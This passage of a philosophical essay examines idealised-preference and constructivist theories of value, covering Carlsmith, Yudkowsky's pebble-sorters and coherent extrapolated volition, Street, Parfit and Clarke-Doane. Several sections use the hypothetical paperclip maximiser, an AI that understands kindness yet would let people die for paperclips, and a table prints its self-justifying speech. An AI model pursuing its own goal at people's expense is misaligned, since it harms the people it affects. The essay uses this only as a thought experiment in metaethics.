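The order in which someone receives evidence does not normally affect the conclusion they should reach. Suppose a detective thinks the odds that a suspect is guilty are 1 to 1. A fingerprint triples the odds, and a weak alibi halves them. She ends up with odds of 1.5 to 1 whichever she learns about first, because 1 × 3 × ½ equals 1 × ½ × 3. If Nadia's experiences were evidence about how good solitude is, and she weighed that evidence properly, their order should not matter either.

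An idealiser might reply that Nadia gives too much weight to whatever happened last. If she counted the retreat and the community equally, the order would make no difference. But "too much" is hard to define if there is no independent fact about how good solitude is. Perhaps living in a community after a retreat taught her to see the retreat as lonely, while a retreat after a community would have taught her to see the community as stifling, and neither view need be an error.

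We could also average over the two orders, which gives (0.375 + 0.625)/2 = 0.5. This is the weight Nadia started with, and she would not have it after either order. Averaging saves us from choosing an order, but we then have to choose how much each order counts, and it isn't obvious that they should count equally. If Nadia is shy and would go on the retreat first nine times out of ten, we might count the orders in that proportion and get 0.9 × 0.375 + 0.1 × 0.625 = 0.4, which favours company. With ten experiences instead of two, there are 3,628,800 possible orders, and someone has to decide which experiences to include and how long each should last.

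Suppose that Nadia and her sister, who starts at 0.9, both alternate between retreats and communities for years. Each round of one retreat and one community divides the difference between them by four, so after five rounds less than a thousandth of it remains. They both settle at about 1/3 if every round ends with the community, and at about 2/3 if every round ends with the retreat. The sisters come to agree despite their different starting points only because they followed the same schedule, and a different schedule would have made them agree on something else. Convergence between people from different backgrounds is therefore not enough to show that they have discovered anything.

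Nobody knows how closely real reflection resembles this model. The students who priced an unpleasant noise gave different answers depending on the order of the questions, but pricing a noise is very different from deciding how to live. In Carlsmith's more realistic example, a man meets Suzy at a party. She loves the Stoics, is interested in cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical job. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. If he had read Seneca before meeting her, or had never gone to the party, his values might have developed quite differently.

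### Choosing a procedure without consulting the person

Carlsmith asks whether we could specify the right procedure without appealing to the attitudes of the person we are idealising. Full information is the best candidate. If there are no independent values, someone who knows all the facts has no reason to put off a decision to learn more. But she may still have conflicting desires. If facts cannot determine what an ordinary person should want for its own sake, more facts cannot determine it for a fully informed person either.

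The procedure therefore needs further rules, which are hard to justify. Many philosophers recommend reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts her general principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. To do this, she has to decide how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. She might borrow standards from the sciences, where we can test which ways of reasoning lead to the truth. But Carlsmith sees no clear reason to apply those standards to values if, as an idealiser believes, there is no independent truth about values to discover.

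He illustrates the difficulty with a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too, and has to decide whether her idealised self should read it. She now thinks of it as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that it had shown her a better way to live. She can predict this change, but she cannot tell from the prediction which opinion to trust.

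We might try to distinguish persuasion from brainwashing by asking whether the method would have worked with any message. An orator who could convince people of anything would fail this test. But the novel may work only because of what it says, so it passes, and it also seems to meet Brandt's requirement that information should affect desires through its content. Love of one's home town fails, since someone raised elsewhere would probably have loved that place instead, yet hardly anyone regards it as the result of brainwashing.

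### Consulting the person as she is

If nothing outside the person settles how she should reflect, she might settle it herself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of artificial intelligence, made a well-known proposal of this kind in 2004. He proposed that a very powerful AI system should aim to fulfil humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act on these wishes where they agreed, and it would respect people's wishes about how to extrapolate what they want.

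Using people's actual attitudes to choose the idealising procedure is attractive partly because the standard is then their own. If a jealous man wishes he were not jealous, we imagine him without his jealousy because that is who he wants to be, not because a philosopher disapproves. This approach is also a natural way to develop Beaulieu's reply about ideals, but Carlsmith finds several difficulties with it.

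People may be torn about who they want to be. A woman might admire both a saint's patience and a revolutionary's anger, and have no settled view about which she would rather have. Idealising her could resolve this conflict only if we already knew how to idealise her. Carlsmith compares this to telling a group that cannot agree on a voting method to choose one by a vote, using the best method.

It is also unclear why wishes about oneself should overrule other desires. Harriet, in another of his examples, has a sadistic desire for a colleague to fail, and wishes she did not. Most of us are glad to side with her wish. But suppose a man who is devoted to his disabled son has read too much about successful businessmen, and so wishes he were more ruthless. He would be better off ignoring that wish.

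Finally, if a person's present attitudes determine the right way to idealise her, she cannot be wrong about what that way is. If a man wanted to fix his opinions at twenty and never hear another argument, his idealised self would be as ignorant as he is. Yet people do change their minds about how to reflect. If Marta learned that her favourite method of moral reasoning would lead her to abandon her brother, she might well conclude that the method was flawed.

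### Why self-endorsement is too easy

It would be circular to answer that the man of twenty would choose a better procedure if he were idealised, because we cannot know what he would choose until we know how to idealise him. An idealiser could instead require only that people who have gone through a procedure would choose it.

Far too many procedures would qualify. People whom the novel has turned into egoists will probably be glad they read it. If someone brainwashed you into caring only about making paperclips, you might well believe the brainwashing had shown you what matters, since it led you to the only thing you now think worth doing. Beth, the philosopher whose dean had her brainwashed, also approves of her new devotion to work.

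More checking does not obviously help. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself who think for a thousand years and take no step unless ten other copies would approve of it after thinking for another thousand. He then asks why not a hundred copies, or a billion years, or further copies to check the checkers. An ordinary inquiry can stop when more checking is unlikely to correct enough errors to be worth the trouble. But on an idealising account, the outcome is supposed to determine what counts as an error, so it is hard to say when the copies have checked enough.

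### Hoping for agreement

None of this would matter much if every reasonable procedure led to the same values. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. The order of Nadia's experiences might stop mattering after a few years, and all his own possible galactic selves might want much the same things. Nobody can test this, so it is hard to do more than compare reasons for and against expecting it.

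In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that we should not expect most people to converge on the correct moral view and be motivated to act on it, even in a future with far more opportunity for reflection. They put more hope in bargaining, because people who care about different things can often each get much of what they want. But bargaining still leaves the parties with different values, so it cannot produce the single result that discovery requires. Their argument is about whole societies, so it does not show that one person's reflection would lead to several results.

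A better reply is that idealised selves need not agree about everything. Carlsmith doubts that many of his idealised selves would want to spend their lives eating bricks, and is confident that it would be a mistake for him to torture cats. In the model, Nadia ends up at either 0.375 or 0.625, so both of her possible idealised selves would reject a life with no company and a life with no time alone. We can then say that such lives are bad relative to Nadia, even though there is no exact fact about how much solitude would be best. Baldness is vague in the same way, since some people are definitely bald although nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to become bald.

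This reply preserves much of the idealising account, since Yudkowsky's proposal and many practical decisions need only partial agreement. But it helps mostly with questions people can already answer. Carlsmith does not need a galactic advisor to know that he should not torture cats. He might consult one about whether to become religious, have children or give away his money, and his idealised selves may disagree about these questions. If they do, comparing the disagreement to the vagueness of "bald" is not enough, because the borderline cases include the choices that would most affect his life.

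### An interim guide

We can also use idealisation as practical advice without treating it as a definition of value. A tired man facing a difficult decision does well to wait until he has slept. If he has more time, he can read, talk to people who disagree with him and imagine the consequences for others. At each stage he can let his slightly better-informed self decide what to do next, rather than defer at once to an idealised self he would not recognise. This is sensible whether he thinks he is discovering independent values or just working out what he cares about.

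The method works best at the beginning, when it removes exhaustion, panic and obvious ignorance. After that, the man faces more controversial choices, such as whether to read the egoist's novel, or whether to weaken his loyalty to his family for the sake of consistency. A small step is easier to assess than a large one, but many small steps can lead him to values he would have rejected at the start.

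Someone with no firm values plausibly has nothing to lose by deferring to an idealising procedure, even if he doesn't know whether reflection converges. If it does, he will reach the right result, and if it doesn't, one result is as good as another. But suppose a lifelong pacifist learns that one reasonable procedure would leave her a pacifist and another would make her an enthusiastic soldier. By her present standards these results are not equally good, so she would risk something she cares about by deferring to whichever procedure she happened to meet first.

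### Deferring as a choice

Carlsmith concludes that people cannot leave all their choices to an idealised self, because they have to choose which self to consult and how far to trust it. He thinks this makes idealised-preference accounts closer to existentialism than many of their defenders realise. A person partly creates her values, throughout her reflection as well as at the end, rather than simply uncovering values that her psychology already contained.

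He still finds idealised selves useful. He sometimes imagines a ghostly version of himself who can go anywhere in space and time and see other people's lives as clearly as his own. If this ghost told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen, partly because it is not much cleverer than he is. If it built a civilisation of ghosts that kept expanding their minds for ages, he would want to know what they came to value, but he would become less and less sure that he should value it too.

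This view does not remove the contingency. If the musician decides to trust her better-informed self, she probably does so because someone taught her to respect reflection, and she might have grown up in a family that trusted tradition instead. Carlsmith also acknowledges that a choice that answers to no standard may seem arbitrary. He has no complete solution to this problem, but he thinks such a choice need not be like picking one of two identical tins, where the person is indifferent between them, because someone deciding which self to trust may care enormously.

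A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. He seemed to assume that he would then have to accept Voldemort's values as his own. Carlsmith answers that the friend could still choose whether to follow that self. He could reject Voldemort and the parts of himself that led to that result, even if every idealisation procedure produced it.

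## The reply that value is simply what matters to us

Carlsmith's friend could refuse to follow a self who turned out like Voldemort because he already cared about the people Voldemort would hurt. He could not have justified this refusal to Voldemort, who doesn't care about them. If the Demand premise is true, that is a serious failing, since a standard of value worth tracking needs a better claim than its rivals have. But perhaps the friend needs no such claim. Someone who asks why the things that matter to us should matter, but won't let us appeal to any of them in reply, may be asking for a justification that nobody could give. Eliezer Yudkowsky defends this reply with a theory of what the word "right" refers to, and Sharon Street with a theory of where reasons come from.

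### The pebble-sorters

Yudkowsky's fable *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* describes a species whose only passion is arranging pebbles in correct heaps. Its members can't say what makes a heap correct. They built heaps of 23 and 29, and a great leader called Biko once built a heap of 91, which his followers copied. Over the centuries educated opinion turned against 91, and the pebble-sorters scattered the heaps of 91, even Biko's original, made of 91 different gemstones. Later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1,957, until a philosopher set a heap of 19 beside a heap of 103.

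Readers can work out that the pebble-sorters approve of heaps with a prime number of pebbles, but the pebble-sorters cannot. Since 91 = 7 × 13 and 1,957 = 19 × 103, neither is prime. Biko was therefore wrong by a standard he was already using, though he could not have stated it. The Heap Relativists, a group of pebble-sorting philosophers, say that opinions about heaps merely change with fashion. They are wrong too, because there was a fact about 91 to discover, even though no fact about numbers requires anyone to care about primes.

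When the pebble-sorters decide to build artificial intelligence, they also wrongly assume that a superintelligent machine would recognise the correct heaps and build only those, because more intelligent creatures have always built better heaps. A machine could know that 8 is not prime and still build heaps of 8. Yudkowsky thinks people make the same mistake when they expect any sufficiently intelligent mind to care about human happiness. His best-known counterexample is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that could understand every argument for kindness and still aim only to make as many paperclips as possible.

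### A fixed standard called "right"

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Meaning of Right*, distinguishes two ways of understanding the word "sexy". In the first, whether someone is sexy depends on who is looking, so the question has no answer until we name an admirer. In the second, "sexy" refers to one particular taste, and someone with a different taste is not judging sexiness. Yudkowsky treats "right" in the second way. He thinks it refers to a particular, enormously complicated standard that people apply without being able to write down. This standard includes whether anyone died, whether people are happy and in control of their lives, and whether justice was done.

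Suppose someone slips you a pill that makes you want to kill people. If "right" meant whatever the agent wants most, killing would be right for you once the pill took effect. On Yudkowsky's view, your aims would change but what is right would not. Let R(V, x) be how highly a set of concerns V ranks an action x, let H be human concerns as they are, and let K be the concerns you would have after taking the pill. Then

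right(x) = R(H, x).

The pill changes your concerns from H to K, but the formula still contains H. You would act on R(K, x), and Yudkowsky would say that something other than morality was controlling you. So the obvious reason to refuse the pill is that people would die if you took it.

On this view, what is right depends on human concerns, yet people can be wrong about it. Yudkowsky compares rightness to the remainder when we divide a number of objects by five. Seventeen pebbles leave a remainder of 2 whether or not anybody notices, but nobody would find that remainder by examining the pebbles for an extra ingredient. The comparison makes rightness look more definite than it may be. Anyone who divides 17 by 5 correctly gets the same remainder, whereas Nadia's feelings about solitude depended on whether she went on a retreat before or after living in a community. Yudkowsky's standard includes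 the moral arguments that would sway him if he heard them, but only as far as such an extrapolation is coherent.

He thinks there is little left to explain once we know what "good" refers to. If we replace the word with what it stands for, "Why is happiness good?" becomes "Why is happiness on a list that begins with happiness?", which he compares to asking why 4 equals 4. He also thinks an external authority would not help, because if a great light in the sky told us that pain was better than happiness and that we should kill babies, we would still have to decide whether to obey it.

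### Lewis on what we are actually disposed to value

David Lewis considered a similar proposal, which ties the word "value" to the dispositions we *actually* have. On this proposal, seasickness and petty sleaze (his examples) would not have been values even if human beings had been disposed to value them.

Lewis thought this made the worry about contingency harder to express but did not remove it, since people who valued seasickness could tie their word for value to their own dispositions. Yudkowsky's formula has the same limitation. It explains why we should not call killing right when we imagine taking the pill, but people who had always had the concerns K could write right(x) = R(K, x) and refuse a pill that would make them kind.

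The fixed reference still blocks an inference that many people find alarming, from "we might have cared about something else" to "anything would be fine if we cared about it". A woman who learns that her ancestors might have evolved to enjoy cruelty can correctly say that cruelty would have been wrong even then. The critic can accept this and still ask why our standard has more authority than the one those ancestors would have given us. A rule about what our word refers to cannot answer that question.

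### Street's practical standpoint

Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes Street's 2008 definition, on which a fact is a reason for someone to do something if, and because, their judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. This account does not depend on what any word refers to. Suppose a woman judges that her sister's illness is a reason to visit this weekend. She also thinks that family matters more than a tidy house, that she should keep the promise she made in the spring, and that her work can wait. If her judgement about the illness stands up to these other judgements, the illness is a reason for her to visit.

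This view is called constructivism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* defines it broadly, as the view that what we believe, desire or choose, rather than some prior reality, determines which judgements about what we ought to do are correct. Most idealised-preference accounts would fit that definition. Street's *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010) argues against defining the view by its use of a procedure. Street instead defines it by what follows from within the practical standpoint, the point of view of someone who already values some things. The standards of scrutiny then come from the woman's own standpoint, so Street does not have to find an ideal procedure and then explain why anyone should follow it.

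The woman can question any of these judgements. She might use her views about trust to decide whether the promise really matters, then question those views while relying on others. But if she gives up all her judgements at once and asks whether the whole set was correct, she has nothing left that could count for or against an answer. It is like asking whether Leeds is further north without saying further north than where. The question is incomplete, so "no" would be the wrong response. Street's constructivism therefore allows that things matter, but only from the standpoint of someone who already values something.

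Christine Korsgaard, following Kant, thinks that reasoning about what to do commits everyone to some moral principles, whatever they happen to value. If she is right, the musician, the farmer and even the most hostile stranger would share part of their standard, and that part would have no rival. Street denies that practical reasoning alone commits everyone to moral principles. On her view, what you have reason to do depends on the values you start with, which are contingent. She finds this easier to accept than realists do because, as *A Darwinian dilemma for realist theories of value* (Street, 2006) argued, only realists have to explain how evolution led us to independent truths about value.

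Street has maintained that one judgement about reasons, constructivism itself, is true from every possible standpoint. Guardo argues that this is inconsistent with her constructivism about reasons for belief. This matters here because Street seems to be telling everyone, including people who disagree, that "the question from nowhere has no answer". She could claim only that it has no answer from standpoints like ours. That would be enough for people who wanted to stop worrying about their own values, but it would not show that a critic, judging from her own standpoint, had made a mistake.

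### The paperclip maximiser's speech

Suppose the paperclip maximiser has a word, "clippy", for whatever leads to the most paperclips. It can then defend its aims exactly as Yudkowsky defends ours.

| Question | A human's answer | The paperclip maximiser's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcome do I aim at? | The right one | The clippy one |
| What if a pill changed my aims? | Killing would still be wrong | Wasting steel on hospitals would still be unclippy |
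| Why not adopt the other's standard? | It would be wrong to let people die for the sake of paperclips | It would be unclippy to save people at the expense of paperclips |
| Is the other one contradicting me? | No, it is talking about what is clippy | No, it is talking about what is right |

Yudkowsky accepts all this. He says that humans are better than pebble-sorters, that pebble-sorters are "p-better" than humans, and that both species could agree on both points. He rejects only the idea that "better" and "p-better" express rival opinions about the same thing.

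The symmetry shows that a speech of this kind does not support its conclusion. Someone undecided between people and paperclips who heard both speeches would still be undecided. So if the Demand premise is true, Yudkowsky has not met the demand. He cannot say that our standard has a better claim than the machine's without using our sense of "better", and the machine can do the same with "clippier".

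A paperclip maximiser could give the same reply, but this gives us no reason to take paperclips more seriously. An honest witness and a lying one may both say "I am telling the truth", and a juror learns nothing from those words, but the honest witness still has no reason to doubt what she saw. The symmetry matters to the juror, who has to choose between the witnesses from outside. It is hard to see who could be in that position between people and paperclips, since someone who cared about nothing at all would have no reason to want the matter settled.

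The comparison with witnesses is weaker than Yudkowsky needs in one way, because what happened makes one witness right and the other wrong, while no further fact does this for us and the machine. He also compares morality to reasoning, which we have to use when we assess it. Imagine farmers who expect the future to be unlike the past. When their harvests fail, they say that their method has always failed before, so by their own rule it is now bound to succeed. We can't refute them without relying on our rule, but we don't abandon it. Their crops keep dying, though, while a well-made paperclip maximiser can go on producing paperclips for ever. The comparison with reasoning supports continuing to use our standards despite the existence of a rival, but it doesn't show that ours are better.

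The reply is also most convincing against values remote from our own, such as caring about paperclips, but these trouble people least. The musician can easily imagine loving the land. She shares the farmer's views about honesty, friendship and hard work, and if she were offered a farm tomorrow, she might have to judge between the two lives. Her existing concerns may settle the question, but if they don't, telling her that value is simply what matters to her won't help her decide.

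### Coherent eccentrics and future Tuesdays

Street tests her own view with people she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, whose values are consistent, well informed and very strange. One example, from Allan Gibbard, is a coherent version of the emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs about suffering, and no affection or shame that might count against causing it. On Street's account he has most reason to torture people, and she accepts this. His reason has no authority over the rest of us, just as the fact that Beadie ought to kick puppies, on Ventham's theory, has none over other people. We have every reason to stop him. Street can also point out that actual tyrants are probably different, since they usually want admiration, love someone or resent being treated as they treat others, and those attitudes give us something to appeal to. This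 is true, but it makes cruelty a mistake only for tyrants who have such attitudes.

Derek Parfit's most famous eccentric is an imaginary man who harms only himself. He cares about his future in the ordinary way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be just as bad on a Tuesday, and he has no strange beliefs about Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds his pain as much as anyone would. Parfit thought the man's preference was obviously irrational.

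Street defended the man's indifference in a paper that distinguishes two interpretations of the case. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) explains that if his preferences change at midnight, he is effectively at war with himself. He schedules the operation on Monday, and on Tuesday he desperately wishes he had chosen another day. He is like Faith, the pilot, whose preferences differed before and after a pill, so an idealiser will get different answers depending on when she asks him. If his indifference lasts through Tuesday, it is doubtful that he is in agony, because minding a sensation terribly seems to be part of what agony is. In that case, his choice is peculiar but not obviously foolish.

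This weakens the example but leaves its main point. When the man minds his pain on Tuesday, he has an objection to his own plan. But he makes the plan on Monday, when nothing he values gives him a reason to listen to his later self. A vivid forecast of the pain might change the minds of most people like him, but Parfit can stipulate that it leaves this man unmoved. An idealiser could add a rule that everyone must care equally about all parts of their future, but that rule would not come from the man's preferences.

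Parfit's own explanation is that the man has a reason to avoid the agony whether or not he now cares about it. According to a summary on the website Farnam Street, Parfit thought we can see this just as we can see that 1 + 1 = 2. He also argued that if there are no objective normative truths, nothing matters, according to the abstract of *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016), a book that contains replies by philosophers he had criticised, including Street. He meant that nothing would be worth caring about, even if people went on caring. Defenders of this reply think there is nothing to explain beyond the fact that people care.

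Parfit is persuasive about pain. It is very hard to believe that the man on Monday is making no mistake, and the rarity of such men doesn't make it much easier. Street can reply that this judgement comes from our own standpoint, which evolution gave us, and that Darwin's bees would find their sacred duty equally obvious. But only bees would find that duty obvious, whereas agony is awful to any creature in it, including Parfit's man when Tuesday comes. If this gives avoiding agony a better claim than its rivals, that is because agony is special in a way that music, solitude and a quiet life are not. So even if Parfit has found an exception, Street could still be right about most of what people care about.

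### Williamson and Clarke-Doane on another community's "good"

Realists have their own answer to the suggestion that "good" merely refers to what our community cares about. Street argued against realists such as Richard Boyd, who think "good" picks out a natural property in roughly the way "water" does. Another community's word might pick out a different property, and she saw no standard independent of both communities' attitudes that would make one sense of "good" better than the other. Timothy Williamson replied in *Good as Usual* (2025), and Clarke-Doane examines his reply in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026).

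Williamson points out that both communities may be stating truths that don't depend on anyone's mind. What each word refers to depends on its speakers, but that is true of every word. The communities might also disagree about which of their distinctions is more "natural", that is, which better matches real divisions in the world, as a chemist's classification of metals does better than sorting them by colour. If ours is more natural, our word is in one sense better than theirs.

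Clarke-Doane agrees with most of this but thinks it does not solve the practical problem. Suppose that in some emergency we ought to kill one person to save five, and that the other community has a word, "ought-twin", that applies instead to letting the five die. Both communities may know everything about what we ought to do and what we ought-twin to do, and so disagree about no facts, but only one of them can have its way. We ought to be guided by what we ought to do, but we also ought-twin to be guided by what we ought-twin to do, so neither fact settles whether to kill the one person.

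He also does not think naturalness can settle the question. He borrows an example from Matti Eklund about two communities with different words for "tasty". Suppose a chemical element turns out to be present in all the food that one community likes, so that its word picks out a more natural property. Nobody would conclude that this community had better taste in food. If someone insists that naturalness in her sense does carry authority, the other community can have its own version, naturalness-twin, and the same problem arises again.

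Yudkowsky's "right" and "p-right" are related in the same way as "ought" and "ought-twin", so Clarke-Doane's argument applies to him too. Knowing that "right" refers to a certain standard does not settle whether to follow it. Yudkowsky seems to see this, because he remarks in *The Meaning of Right* that the absence of morality would not stop you from helping others. Your concern for people then decides whether to follow the standard, and the theory of reference adds very little.

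But the argument is just as awkward for the critic, because Clarke-Doane directs it at every theory on which judgements about what we ought to do state facts, including the most uncompromising realism. If he is right, independent values wouldn't meet the Demand premise either, since a person could know all about them and still ask whether to be guided by them. He thinks only a commitment or intention can settle that question. Many realists will reply that someone who fully grasps that she ought to do something won't still be asking this, unless she is weak-willed or confused. Clarke-Doane answers that if this describes a further fact, the other community will have its own counterpart to that fact, and if it expresses a commitment, the commitment is what settles the question.

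He may draw this conclusion too quickly, since a realist can deny that knowing what you ought to do is one more piece of information to consult. Still, a good example supports him. To decide whether to rescue a drowning child, you need to know that she is drowning and that you can reach her, but you don't also need to know that rescuing her would be good.

### Who "we" are

"What matters to us" can refer to one standard only if we care about much the same things. Yudkowsky hopes that people with normal human brains do, at least after enough reflection. Suppose three people find a pie in a wood. Each will probably think of dividing it into thirds. If one is a psychopath who demands the whole pie, equal division is still fair, because "fair" does not mean "acceptable to everyone".

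This is plausible for an easy case like the pie that nobody baked. Harder disputes are a problem because Yudkowsky's standard includes whatever arguments would finally move a person. If different arguments would finally move you and me, we are using the word "right" for two standards. He suggests that when two people argue about what is right, they are comparing guesses about what they would think if they knew all the facts and had a million years to reflect. Their considered views might be much closer than their present ones, but he admits that they might not be. In that case, two people who had argued about abortion all their lives could turn out to have been talking about different things, like a human and a pebble-sorter.

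Choosing a larger or smaller "we" does not solve the problem. If it includes all human beings, the standard may give no answer where they differ, and Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition was meant to act only where they agree. If it includes only the speaker and people like her, as on Lewis's theory, the standard gives more answers, but other groups will have their own. A woman who belongs to a tolerant minority in an intolerant country would also need to know which people count as like her. She cannot settle this by asking who has the right values, because the standard is supposed to determine which values are right.

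Yudkowsky's usual example of moral progress is that people stopped thinking they should enslave defeated enemies, and he wants to say that our ancestors were mistaken. This could mean that slaveholders would have rejected slavery if they had fully worked out their own concerns, so that they were wrong in the way that Biko was wrong about 91. That may well be true of many slaveholders, but nobody can be sure what would have persuaded people who died long ago. It could also mean that slavery is wrong by our standard. That is certainly true, but a slaveholder whose concerns really supported slavery would then be no more mistaken about them than a pebble-sorter is about primes.

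### Two readings of "what matters to us"

Even when a person thinks only about her own life, "what matters to me is what matters" can mean two things. It may mean that she cares about what she cares about, which is trivially true of everyone, including the paperclip maximiser. Or it may mean that she should defer to what she would care about after idealisation, which is a substantive claim that many people would reject.

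Suppose Marta cares most about a quiet life, but would care most about politics after years of reflection. It is trivially true that she cares about what she cares about, and it would still be true after she had reflected. This gives her no help in choosing between quiet and politics, so it cannot support an idealised-preference account over the simple theory that her good is whatever she wants now. The claim that she should defer to her reflective preferences would favour politics, but that claim is not trivially true, so she needs a reason to accept it.

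Yudkowsky's account seems to draw on both readings. "What is right is what is right" is as trivial as he says. But his standard also includes the results of moral arguments he has not yet heard, so he regards his present values as an approximation to something better, which is not a trivial claim. Someone else might regard her own present values as complete and any argument that could change them as a danger, and we could not prove her wrong by appealing to the meaning of "right".

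A defender can try to connect the two readings by supposing again that Marta already wants to live by what she would value on reflection. Deferring to her idealised self would then matter to her. This seems the best version of the reply, because it gives idealised preferences a role without claiming that they have any authority beyond what she gives them.

But a wish to be corrected has to compete with her other wishes. Suppose she gives the quiet life a weight of 6, a life in politics a weight of 1, and living by her reflective values a weight of 4. If reflection would favour politics, her scores are

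quiet life: 6

politics: 1 + 4 = 5.

Marta's present preferences imply that she should stay where she is. If the wish had a weight of 7, politics would score 8 and she should defer. In both cases her present preferences decide the matter, and her idealised ones count only to the extent that she now wants to follow them. A defender who relies on the wish has therefore given up the original definition's claim that things are valuable because we would prefer them after idealisation. Politics would instead be valuable for Marta because she now wants strongly enough to follow her idealised preference. Idealisation would have no authority for someone without the wish.

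The defender might insist that a wish about how to settle one's other wishes should overrule them. But the father who wished he were more ruthless would have done better to ignore that wish, so a wish should not overrule others just because it is about oneself.

The strategy is much more successful with mistakes of fact. The man with the glass of petrol wants a drink that will not poison him, so he already has a reason to welcome the correction, and hardly anyone who wants something would rather be wrong about what it is. A wish to have one's ultimate aims replaced is less common and usually comes with conditions. Yudkowsky wants to hear the arguments that might change his mind, but he also says he would not give up his wish to save lives even if he could do so at will. If one of those arguments would take that wish away, he would have to choose between his wish to hear it and his wish to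 save lives, both of which already matter to him.
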